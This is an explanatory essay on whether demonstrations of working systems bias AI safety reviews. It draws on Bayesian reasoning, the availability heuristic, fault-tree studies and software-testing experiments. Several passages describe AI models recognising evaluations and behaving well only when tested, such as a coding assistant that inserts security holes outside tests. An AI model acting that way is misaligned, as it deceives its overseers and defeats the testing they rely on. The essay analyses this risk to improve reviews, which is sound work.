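# Do demonstrations of working AI systems bias safety reviews toward visible failures?

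## What a demonstration can tell a safety reviewer

People often judge whether an AI system is safe partly by watching it work or trying it themselves. A company shows a new assistant on a stage, an official spends an afternoon typing questions into a chatbot, or a clinic tries out a note-taking program for a week. Each of these is a demonstration, which here means a presentation or short hands-on trial of a working system under conditions that someone has chosen. A safety review is the wider process of deciding whether a system is safe enough to release or use. It may also draw on written arguments and on evaluations, which are repeatable tests of a model's abilities or behaviour with defined scoring. The worry is that reviewers focus on the failures a demonstration can show and neglect others.

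A visible failure is one that can appear, and that people can recognise, within the time and conditions of a demonstration. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a famous event, for example, anyone in the room who knows the year can catch it. Hidden failures are rare, delayed or strategic. A rare failure happens so seldom that it probably won't appear in a short trial. If a dictation program drops the word "not" from one medical note in fifty thousand, a clinic's week-long trial will almost certainly go well. A delayed failure does harm only after long or repeated use, as when a homework helper pleases a pupil every evening but leaves that pupil unable to write an essay alone a year later. A strategic failure stays hidden because the system behaves differently when someone is testing it. For example, a coding assistant might write careful code whenever it detected a test, but insert security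 holes into the code it wrote at work.

Ordinary machines have also behaved differently in tests than in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode until it was over. It also cites HP printers that accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing but began rejecting them after a firmware update, with the change timed to take effect several months later. People programmed this behaviour into those machines. Some AI models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on an international scientific review. Kovařík and colleagues point out that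 a model doesn't need desires or real understanding to cause this problem. It only has to act as if it were reasoning strategically, as the cars did.

The charge that demonstrations bias safety reviews bundles together three claims:

- Demonstrations carry little information about hidden failures.
- Reviewers fail to allow for this.
- Vivid failures draw attention and money away from hidden ones.

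Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The claim about information is mostly a matter of probability and requires no psychology. The claim about reviewers requires evidence of what they conclude, because a reviewer who watches a smooth demonstration, notes that the flaw could not have shown up in it, and keeps worrying has made no mistake. The claim about attention and money requires evidence of how people spend their hours and budgets. It could hold even if everyone's probability estimates were sound, for instance if an embarrassing video forces a company to fix the problem it shows before anything else.

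### What an unbiased reviewer would do

Calling a reviewer biased requires a standard for what an unbiased reviewer would conclude from the same demonstration. Bayes' rule provides that standard by specifying how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how probable the flaw was beforehand (the prior probability), how often a flawed system would produce this evidence, and how often a sound system would.

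Suppose 1,000 systems each give one demonstration, and 10% of them have a certain flaw, so 100 are flawed and 900 are sound. A sound system gives a clean demonstration 99% of the time and crashes or slips in the other 1%. How much a reviewer can learn from a clean demonstration depends on how often the flawed systems also give one.

| | Flaw usually shows: flawed systems look clean 20% of the time | Flaw stays hidden: flawed systems look clean 99% of the time |
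|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations by the 100 flawed systems | 20 | 99 |
| Clean demonstrations by the 900 sound systems | 891 | 891 |
| Chance that a system with a clean demonstration is flawed | 20 out of 911, about 2% | 99 out of 990, exactly 10% |

Written as a formula, with the upright bar read as "given", the rule is:

P(flaw | clean) = P(clean | flaw) × P(flaw) ÷ [P(clean | flaw) × P(flaw) + P(clean | sound) × P(sound)]

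For the flaw that usually shows, that is 0.20 × 0.10 ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90), or 0.022.

The audience may see exactly the same performance in both columns. The columns differ in what a flawed system would have done, which nobody can watch. In these terms, a reviewer is biased if they treat the hidden flaw like the one that usually shows. For example, they might come away 98% sure that the system is sound when they were 90% sure beforehand and the demonstration gave them no reason to be more confident.

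A failed demonstration can be just as uninformative about a flaw. When the flaw usually shows, 80 flawed systems and 9 sound ones fail, so a failure raises the chance of the flaw from 10% to about 90%. When the flaw stays hidden, 1 flawed system and 9 sound ones fail, so the chance is still 10%. That failure may well reveal a different problem that needs fixing.

So an unbiased reviewer doesn't distrust demonstrations in general, and for a flaw that would usually show in one, the drop from 10% to 2% is right. But the reviewer has to ask of each flaw whether it would usually show, because an afternoon with a chatbot can be good evidence of whether it is usually polite but not of what it does once in a hundred thousand conversations.

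Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red teaming, a more formal kind of testing in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a method of attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against safe ones, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If another method succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure is no evidence either way. Testers commonly report only how often their attacks succeed, and Kaur argues that this figure can't distinguish the two methods.

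Repeating a demonstration helps reveal a flaw that is merely rare, though the number of trials needed grows roughly in proportion to the rarity. It may not help at all with a strategic flaw, which the system hides when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code on 1% of tasks, whether or not anyone was testing it, then 1,000 clean tests reduce the probability that it is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. They call this the naïve safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one depends entirely on the 1% assumption. If a misaligned assistant can recognise the tests and behaves well in all of them, it passes as reliably as a sound one, and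 the probability of misalignment is still 50% after 1,000 clean tests.

Nobody has exact figures like these outside worked examples, but a reviewer can still ask whether the evidence is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how reviewers asked this about each claim in an argument by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They graded the answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

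Any method of interpreting a demonstration requires someone to estimate how often a flawed system would show no problems in one. That means imagining a flawed system performing well, which is hard to do right after watching a system that seemed fine.

### Judging by what comes to mind

By the 1970s, psychologists had found several ways in which people depart from Bayes' rule. *Cognitive Processes and Societal Risk Taking* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein) reviews experiments in which people almost ignored prior probabilities once they had specific information about the case at hand. It also describes research psychologists who trusted small samples far too much. A demonstration gives a reviewer specific information about the case at hand, usually from a small sample.

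The habit of mind most relevant to demonstrations is the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named it in *Availability* and thought it mostly sensible, since common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it's much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K in third place, and 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. In another study, people listened to recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. When 99 listeners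 judged whether their list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group wrote down the names they could remember, and recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others.

FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication of the letter result, with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation. The replication is stronger evidence that people make the error than that ease of recall causes it, since people might misjudge letter positions for some other reason. The study of names is better evidence for that cause, because people over-counted the kind of names that others found easier to recall.

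Safety reviewers, however, more often judge how likely a future event is, and rarely count things. Tversky and Kahneman offered conjectures about such judgments but no experiments. They suggested that people judge a future event by trying to construct a story that leads to it. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or very unlikely. Once people have formed one compelling story, they may have trouble thinking of others, particularly ones that end differently. Tversky and Kahneman cite earlier research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to see no need to prepare for losses greater than those from the worst flood in recent memory.

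One of their conjectures bears directly on strategic failure. They suggest that people in a game or a conflict can think of their own plans more easily than their opponent's, and so come to treat the opponent's strategy as more or less fixed, whatever they themselves do. A reviewer who assumed that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested would be making much the same mistake. The mathematics of the naïve safety case for the coding assistant relies on that assumption.

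### Forty-one causes of death

The best-known evidence on availability and judgments of danger comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers arranged 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was.

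People were reasonably good at picking the more common cause of death, with the students right 71% of the time and the League members 77%. They were much worse at judging how much more common it was. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke, and the students estimated on average that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. The students also rated accidents about as deadly as disease, which killed some 15 times as many people. They thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many.

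Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that people tended to overestimate sensational causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones, and they suspected that news coverage was the reason. They found no reports of deaths from diabetes or breast cancer in 184 days of the local newspaper. Homicide was less common than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often. One new group then read an explanation of how memorable and heavily publicised deaths distort judgement, and was told to resist the effect, but did no better than people who hadn't read it. If that carries over to safety reviews, telling reviewers to bear in mind what they haven't seen won't help much.

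The popular lesson of the study, that people overrate dramatic risks because the media do, has weaker support. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data together with later German and Swiss datasets. News coverage favoured dramatic deaths throughout. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the 1978 data, and the three datasets together gave moderate evidence against such a bias. The deaths people could recall among those they knew did predict their estimates. Pachur suggests that people may discount vivid examples when they doubt the source. A reviewer might therefore discount a polished demonstration by the company selling the product. But a reviewer who has personally used a system for an afternoon has something closer to first-hand experience, which people seem to trust. None of these studies tested either possibility.

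Applying the 1978 results to rare failures is also complicated. People in that study generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, but every cause was printed on their sheet, so nobody had to think of botulism unprompted. A demonstration doesn't come with a list of possible failures. Experiments with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a machine can break down, come closer to that situation.

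Availability can therefore lead a reviewer to underestimate a risk that nobody has demonstrated or overestimate one that somebody has. In Tversky and Kahneman's example of overestimation, a driver who passes an overturned car temporarily thinks an accident more likely. Merely talking about a danger may have the same effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes how biologists who openly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research soon regretted it, because people in the public debate forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A staged failure of an AI system could in principle also leave its audience more afraid of that failure than the evidence warrants.

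Inflation of this kind does not by itself show that vivid failures draw money away from hidden ones. Slovic and colleagues mention that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then fall steadily as memories fade. Money follows the vivid event in that case, but the claim also requires that buyers spent less on guarding against other dangers, and the insurance purchases don't show whether they did.

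## What people miss in a list of possible failures

In 1978, three of the researchers who ran the study of causes of death also published an experiment in which people worked from a fault tree with parts missing. Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a system could fail. The failure goes at the top, the main kinds of cause branch off beneath it, and each branch divides into more specific causes. Engineers can also mark whether any one cause is enough to produce the failure or several must occur together, and then combine the probabilities of the causes into a probability for the failure. For a technology too new to have an accident record, such as burying nuclear waste in salt beds, they may have few other ways to estimate the risk. If they forget a branch, their total leaves out its risk.

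### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012, a reprint of the 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used the example of a car that won't start. Their full fault tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and to estimate how many each branch caused.

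Of these students, 93 saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why the tree had a branch for other problems.

Anyone who saw a pruned tree should have put the delays from the missing branches under "all other problems". The researchers could calculate that number by adding up the delays that people with the full tree had assigned to those branches. Slovic and colleagues give the averages, along with those for a group of professional car mechanics who did the same task.

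| Delays per 100 | Students, full tree | Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | Students, no battery, fuel or engine | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
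| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8 | 61.1 | – | 44.1 |

When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, people should have moved 39 of every 100 delays to "all other problems", but they moved only about 6. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing, they should have moved 53 but moved 15. They assigned the rest to the remaining branches. In the first case, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43, although people had no new information about batteries.

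The experiment compared people's answers with those of other students, not with garage records. It shows that the answers depended heavily on which branches people saw, but it can't show which answers were most accurate.

A second study found the same pattern and a result that matters more for safety. Leaving some causes out of the tree also lowered people's estimate of the total risk that a car would fail to start.

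The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics made about 41% of the adjustment they should have and the students 16%. But even with their experience, the mechanics missed more than half of the adjustment. The exact size of their advantage is also uncertain, since there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they too failed to adjust fully for what was missing.

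Professional risk analysts have also left out branches, sometimes with serious results. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but their electrical cables ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five. Slovic and colleagues also point to coal power. People had long counted accidents to miners, a visible failure, among its harms. They were slow to discover the delayed damage that acid rain did to ecosystems, so it was missing from the list. These cases were identified in hindsight, so we can't use them to estimate how often analysts forget something important.

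The researchers also varied how the tree presented its branches. Adding detail made little difference, because people could judge fairly well from a branch's name how troublesome it would look with all its causes listed. But when the tree showed a set of problems as two branches instead of one, people attributed about 30% more failures to it. A safety report with three headings for "wrong answers" and one for "behaves differently when tested" could likewise lead readers to give too much weight to wrong answers, even if every heading was accurate.

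### Why people gave so little to the missing branches

One explanation is the availability heuristic: causes that aren't on the page don't come to mind, so people give them too little weight. But there are at least two others, and they have different implications for safety reviews.

People may have been unsure where a cause belonged. Someone who thought of a loose wire in the ignition system but saw no ignition branch might have counted it under the battery. If so, part of the apparent neglect comes from ambiguous labels rather than forgotten causes.

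Or people may have trusted whoever drew the tree. According to the instructions, the diagram was meant to help them think and showed the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, so a reader could sensibly conclude that anything left off was minor. If this credibility explanation were right, the students would have been misled by the instructions rather than reasoning badly, and a reviewer who distrusted a company's list of risks would mostly avoid the same mistake.

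*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested credibility, availability and ambiguity separately. It varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, had people produce causes of the fault to isolate availability, and had them sort causes into categories to measure ambiguity. Availability was a broad threat to people's estimates, and ambiguity added to the problem wherever the causes or categories were unclear. People had definite ideas about what a credible tree should look like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall. So distrusting a list probably isn't enough protection, because a sceptical reader still has to think of what is missing.

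A later paper, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. This accounts for the effect of splitting a branch, since two branches start with two shares. In five studies, people's estimates leaned towards equal shares whatever the categories were, which the earlier explanations couldn't fully account for. The bias was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

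However, equal shares can't fully explain the car results. Each pruned tree had four branches, so "all other problems" would have started at 25 delays in 100. The right answer was somewhere between 44 and 61, so people who adjusted towards it, even by too little, would have ended above 25. All three groups with pruned trees ended below 25, as one would expect if few of the missing causes had occurred to them.

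### Spelling out the possibilities

*Support Theory* (1994) generalizes these findings. In it, Tversky and Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, people give a higher chance of dying from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although the two phrases mean the same thing. The first phrase "unpacks" the second, which means it replaces a general description with the particular possibilities it covers.

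The theory gives each hypothesis an amount of support, written s, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true, when the alternative is that A is false, is:

P(A rather than not-A) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(not-A)]

Unpacking a hypothesis into specific possibilities tends to increase its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes each one seem more concrete. Suppose a reviewer has just watched a good demonstration, and "this system is safe" has a support of 8 while "something is wrong with it" has a support of 2. The judged probability that the system is safe is 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. A colleague then replaces "something is wrong with it" with "it gives dangerous advice once in a hundred thousand conversations, makes people dependent on it over several months, behaves well only in tests, or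 has some other fault." If this list has a support of 4, the judged probability of safety falls to 8 ÷ 12, or 67%, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new about the system.

In these terms, pruning a fault tree groups several causes under "all other problems", where they get less support than when they were listed separately. Tversky and Koehler also found that the gap between the estimate for a general description and the sum of the estimates for its parts is wider when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Students in the car experiment estimated frequencies, as the number of delays in 100 due to each cause. Reviewers more often judge how likely a failure is, so they might underestimate the missing causes by more than the students did.

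Unpacking doesn't always have this effect, though. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared general descriptions with equivalent ones that listed particular instances, some typical of the category and some not, and their results went against the theory's prediction.

### Does it help to ask what is missing?

If people neglect what isn't listed, the obvious remedy is to make them list it. The closest test of this comes from searches for people lost in the wilderness, where planners mark out a search area and estimate the chance that the missing person is outside it. According to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), the most common reason a search takes too long is that the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it.

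Hill gave 32 men with search-planning experience a map and a fictional case about a deer hunter missing in a wooded part of Nova Scotia. Water surrounded most of the search area, so there were only a few ways out. All the planners first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside or outside the area. Half of them then judged the probability of each of five ways he could have left, while the other half judged the probability that he was in each of five sections inside the area. Everyone then gave their overall estimates again.

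The average estimate that the hunter was outside rose from 19% to 22% among planners who went through the exits, and fell from 16% to 14% among those who went through the sections inside. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had examined in detail.

The planners' separate estimates for the five exits added up to 72% on average, yet the same people then put the overall chance that the hunter had left at 22%. They seem to have taken each exit seriously while considering it, then returned to roughly their original view. A safety reviewer could do the same with a checklist of hidden failures, worrying about each item in turn and still approving the system about as confidently as before.

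Supplying alternatives can also fail altogether. When Leblanc (1996) suggested alternative diagnoses to novice diagnosticians, their belief in the main diagnosis didn't fall.

A higher estimate also isn't always a better one. Hill cites a study in which physicians judged the possible outcomes for a hypothetical heart patient, and their probabilities added up to 164% on average. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste by going through the unlikely ways it could leak. The audience comes away thinking, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong." Hill's hunter was fictional, so nobody can say whether 22% was a better answer than 19%. Hill worries that planners who dwelt on the exits might abandon the marked area too soon, and suggests that half of a planning team should examine each possibility.

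In Hill's study the planners received the five exits ready-made. Thinking of the missing possibilities oneself is harder, and closer to what a reviewer has to do after a demonstration. There is some encouraging evidence that it helps to imagine that a plan has already failed and then explain why. Hill cites several studies in which such techniques significantly reduced overconfidence. People using them have to describe particular failures, which may be why the techniques work better than the general warning about publicity, which made no difference to people judging causes of death.

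### From a diagram to a demonstration

A demonstration resembles a pruned tree. Someone who watches an AI assistant book a flight can see that it might pick the wrong date or airport, but nothing on the screen prompts them to consider what it might do with a customer's card details six months later. In one respect the audience is worse off than the students, who saw a branch for "all other problems" and a note that the list was probably incomplete.

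But participants in the fault-tree experiments read a diagram made up entirely of failures, which at least kept failure in mind, and none of them watched a working machine. The experiments therefore can't show whether watching a system succeed would make it harder to think of other ways it could fail, or would give an experienced reviewer ideas that a diagram wouldn't.

The main task also began with a car that had already failed to start, so the delays had to add up to 100, and any taken from one branch had to be assigned to another. An AI system under review, however, may have no serious flaw. The better guide is therefore the study in which people judged how likely the car was to fail to start at all, and those who saw a pruned tree thought failure less likely. That result is also the most direct reason to expect that a reviewer who has seen only some of the possible failures will feel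 safer than they should.

The explanations apply to AI safety reviews to different degrees. The equal-shares explanation depends on a written set of categories, so that bias is more likely to affect a risk register or a scoring form than an afternoon spent trying out a chatbot. Availability doesn't depend on a list, so it could affect both. The students blamed the battery for more failures when other branches were missing. A garage that trusted their estimates might stock too many batteries, but the study measured only judgements, not spending.

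The remedy may also depend on familiarity. Students could judge a branch from its name because they already had some idea of what a fuel system does and how it goes wrong. "Behaves differently when tested" may mean much less to a reviewer who has never seen an AI system do it. Fischhoff and colleagues could calculate what "all other problems" should have been only because another group had seen the full tree, and nobody has a full tree for a new AI system.

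## Running a program or reading it: experiments with software reviewers

Experiments on software review avoid two problems with the fault-tree experiments, in which nobody watched a working machine or knew the right answers. Researchers take a program whose faults they already know, ask some people to run it and others to read its code, and count the faults each group finds.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes the best-known of these experiments, which a journal published in 1987. The 74 participants were 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, with an average of ten years' experience, and 42 students at the University of Maryland. The four programs were a text formatter, a plotting routine, a set of list operations, and a database of publications. The longest had 365 lines, and together they contained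 34 faults. Many of these were mistakes made by the original programmers, and the researchers added others.

Each person worked on three programs and used a different technique on each:

- Code readers never ran the program. They worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification, the document that sets out what the program should do.
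- Functional testers never saw the code. They used the specification to sort possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, tried inputs from each class and from its edges, and compared the output with the specification.
- Structural testers used the code to choose inputs that would make every statement in the program run at least once. Only afterwards did they receive the specification and check the output against it.

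Among the professionals, code readers found 5.1 faults per program on average, functional testers 4.5 and structural testers 3.3. The readers took about as long as the testers. They found the most faults even though most of their experience was in functional testing and the code had no comments. In one class of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse, while in the other class the three techniques didn't differ significantly.

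Over all 74 people, reading and functional testing found almost the same share of the faults, but they were good at finding different kinds.

| Share of faults found | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Interface | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Computation | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Initialisation | 65% | 75% | 46% |
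| Omission (any fault due to missing code) | 56% | 61% | 39% |

Readers were clearly better at finding interface faults, which are mismatches between a piece of code and something outside it, such as one routine passing another the wrong value. Functional testers were clearly better at finding control faults, which send the program down the wrong path, so that it might add a record it should have rejected. Structural testers were particularly bad at noticing missing code, and 44% of them found no omission faults. This makes sense because no input can run a statement that isn't there. Structural testers also had the source code but did worst overall, so seeing the code doesn't by itself explain the readers' advantage.

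### Why running a program misses faults

All 34 faults could show up in a program's output, given the right input. But the inputs that testers chose made only 68% of them appear, and testers noticed only 70% of those. So out of every 100 faults, testers missed about 32 because they never triggered them, and about 20 more because they didn't report the wrong output when they saw it. One of the faults was a spelling mistake in an error message, "word to long". When it appeared, 73% of testers failed to report it.

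One fault of the untriggered kind was in the database program. Each publication in the database had a three-letter key, and the program used the key ZZZ to mark the end of the input. If a real publication had the key ZZZ, the program ignored it and everything after it. There are 17,576 possible three-letter keys, so a tester who picked keys arbitrarily would almost never pick ZZZ. A code reader would see ZZZ in the condition that ends the program's main loop, and could ask what happens to a publication with that key. Basili and Selby classed this as an interface fault.

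A fault that depends on the date works the same way. Suppose a gym's software calculates when a one-year membership expires by adding one to the year of the joining date. If someone joins on 29 February 2028, the software tries to set the expiry date to 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, and crashes. Only one day in 1,461 triggers the fault, so a demonstration in June won't reveal it. A tester who tries 50 random dates has about a 3% chance of finding it, and one who tries 1,000 has about a 50% chance.

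Running every statement wouldn't help, because the same statement calculates the expiry date every day of the year. In the real experiment, testers ran 97% of the statements on average, and those who ran more didn't find more faults. A code reader sees the faulty statement whatever the date, but still has to think of leap years. A functional tester who thinks of leap years, however, can try 29 February.

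Suppose that a resentful programmer adds a line that deletes the membership list on 14 March 2031. Nothing in the specification would lead even a careful functional tester to try that date. A code reader would find the line hard to miss, and a structural tester should find it too, because they have to make that line run. This example is much closer to the case of the diesel cars, whose makers had programmed them to behave differently under particular conditions.

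### What testers thought they had found

After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the program's faults they had found. On average they said 75%, but they had found 50%.

How accurately reviewers estimated the share of faults they had found depended on the technique they used. The correlation between estimated and actual shares (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.79 for code readers and 0.57 for structural testers. There was no significant correlation for functional testers, who ran the program without seeing its code and had little idea whether they had found most of the faults or only a few. The professionals also preferred functional testing because they felt it was the most effective technique, though they found more faults by reading code.

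This is more relevant than the fault counts to whether reviewers allow for what they haven't seen. A possible explanation, which Basili and Selby didn't test, is that code readers know which parts of the program they didn't understand, while functional testers get no reminder of the inputs they didn't try. Basili and Selby also asked people how many faults they had found, not whether the program was safe enough to use. A tester could overestimate the number of faults found and still be cautious about calling the program safe.

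### Experiments that disagree

Other experiments haven't consistently found that reading is better. Lott and Rombach's *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (1996) surveys four such experiments, including Basili and Selby's. In 1976, Hetzel had 39 students and professionals check three programs, and those who read the code did worse than those who ran it. Two years later, Myers gave 59 IBM software developers a 63-statement program with 15 faults. Functional testers, structural testers and three-person teams inspecting the code did about equally well.

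Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's experiment with students in 1995 and added a stage in which participants had to locate the cause of each failure. The techniques didn't differ significantly in how many failures participants observed. Functional testing was the quickest overall, although code readers needed very little extra time to locate a fault once they had noticed a problem.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, by Roper, Wood and Miller, reports another repeat with 47 students. The techniques were much more effective in combination than alone, as we'd expect if reading and testing catch different faults. But some of the gain may just come from having a second person look, since two people using the same technique don't find exactly the same faults either.

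The strongest disagreement comes from Juristo, Vegas and colleagues (2012), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*. They ran the experiment eight times with a total of 455 students, and six of the runs included code reading. Equivalence partitioning, a form of functional testing, scored 79%, branch testing, a form of structural testing, scored 78%, and code reading scored only 47%.

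These scores aren't directly comparable, because testers got credit for devising an input that would expose a fault, even if they never noticed the failure, while code readers had to report the fault itself. At one site the students had no computers, so the "testers" there never ran a program. If testers would have noticed 70% of the failures, as in Basili and Selby's experiment, their scores would fall to about 55%. This correction is rough because the 70% figure comes from different people and programs, but it removes most of the gap.

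The choice of faults matters even more for hidden failures. Juristo and colleagues used only faults that any of the three techniques could reveal if applied properly. None were interface faults, the type on which Basili and Selby's readers had their clearest advantage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that students are often poor at reading code, but it provides little evidence about faults that ordinary use would almost never trigger.

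The results from Juristo and colleagues cast doubt on any simple rule about which technique suits which type of fault. Supposedly identical types of fault behaved differently in different programs, and the researchers could find no pattern. Code readers did nearly as well as testers on one program and much worse on the other two, and a close look at the programs didn't reveal why. So I wouldn't expect Basili and Selby's percentages for each fault type to hold elsewhere.

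### What this means for demonstrations

The experiments are reasonable evidence that the format of a review affects which faults people find. They don't show that running a program makes people neglect the faults it fails to reveal. Someone who never typed the key ZZZ had no evidence of that fault, so missing it wasn't necessarily a lapse of attention.

To test for neglect, researchers would need one group to run a program and then read its code, and another to spend the same time reading the code without having run it. If the first group found fewer of the faults that running the program hadn't revealed, the successful runs would have done some harm. Participants in Basili and Selby's experiment used all three techniques, but each on a different program, so nobody read code they had just watched working.

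The testers were also better placed to find faults than most audiences. They spent around three hours on each program, chose their own inputs, and knew that it contained faults. People at a demonstration usually see inputs that the presenter chose, and may have no particular reason to expect a fault. Letting them choose the inputs might help less than one would hope. Lott and Rombach report that even Myers's experienced developers largely ignored unconventional inputs and overlooked many of the failures they did trigger. On average they found only a third of the known faults.

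### When there is no code to read

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little until the network produces the kind of output its developers want.

Reviewers lose most of the code reader's advantage when the system is a neural network. In the gym's software, the instruction to delete the membership list on 14 March 2031 is on a line that any programmer can understand. If a neural network had learned to behave differently on that date, the cause would probably be spread over a great many weights, and a reviewer could print out every one of them without seeing anything suspicious. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a network, and some audits give them access to a model's internals for this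 purpose, but they can't read it line by line as they would a program.

Structural testing also loses its value for neural networks, because the ordinary code that runs a network carries out much the same multiplications and additions whatever the user types. One question about the weather could therefore execute nearly every statement in that code while revealing almost nothing about how the model would answer a question about medicine.

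That leaves something like functional testing, which is harder for a chatbot than for a database. Basili and Selby's testers had a short specification that defined the valid inputs and what the program should do with each. No document sorts every possible conversation into classes that a chatbot should treat alike, and trained networks don't reliably treat similar inputs alike. People would also disagree about whether many of a chatbot's answers were failures. If professionals overlooked wrong output when they had a specification to check it against, reviewers without one may well overlook more.

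Reviewers can still read things other than the model's weights. They might find harmful examples in the training data that no demonstration brings out, or learn from the developer's test records that nobody tried a particular kind of input. The software around the model, which controls what it can access and when it must ask for permission, is usually ordinary code, and so is whatever a coding assistant writes. If the assistant inserts a security hole that opens on a single date, a reviewer can look for it in the finished program, even though they can't find the reason for it in the assistant's weights.

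## Two crashes staged in 1984 to show that a technology was safe

The testers in the software experiments could check the output against a specification, but most people who watched two staged crashes in 1984 had only the pictures to judge by. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train into a steel container for nuclear fuel, and the container survived. In December, two American government agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel additive meant to prevent fires, and the airliner burned. Engineers who analyzed the measurements found that the train had hit the container less hard than an earlier test the container had passed, and that the airliner's crash resembled none of the real accidents they looked up.

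### The train and the flask

The Board moved spent fuel from its nuclear power stations by rail, in thick steel containers called flasks. Blythe, Hart and colleagues report in *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project* that the Board had made more than 7,000 such journeys in over 20 years without an accident that released radioactivity. Critics still objected that the Board tested only scale models, and that the official tests involved much lower speeds than a real rail accident could. International rules required a flask to survive a 9-metre fall onto a rigid surface, which it would hit at about 30 miles per hour.

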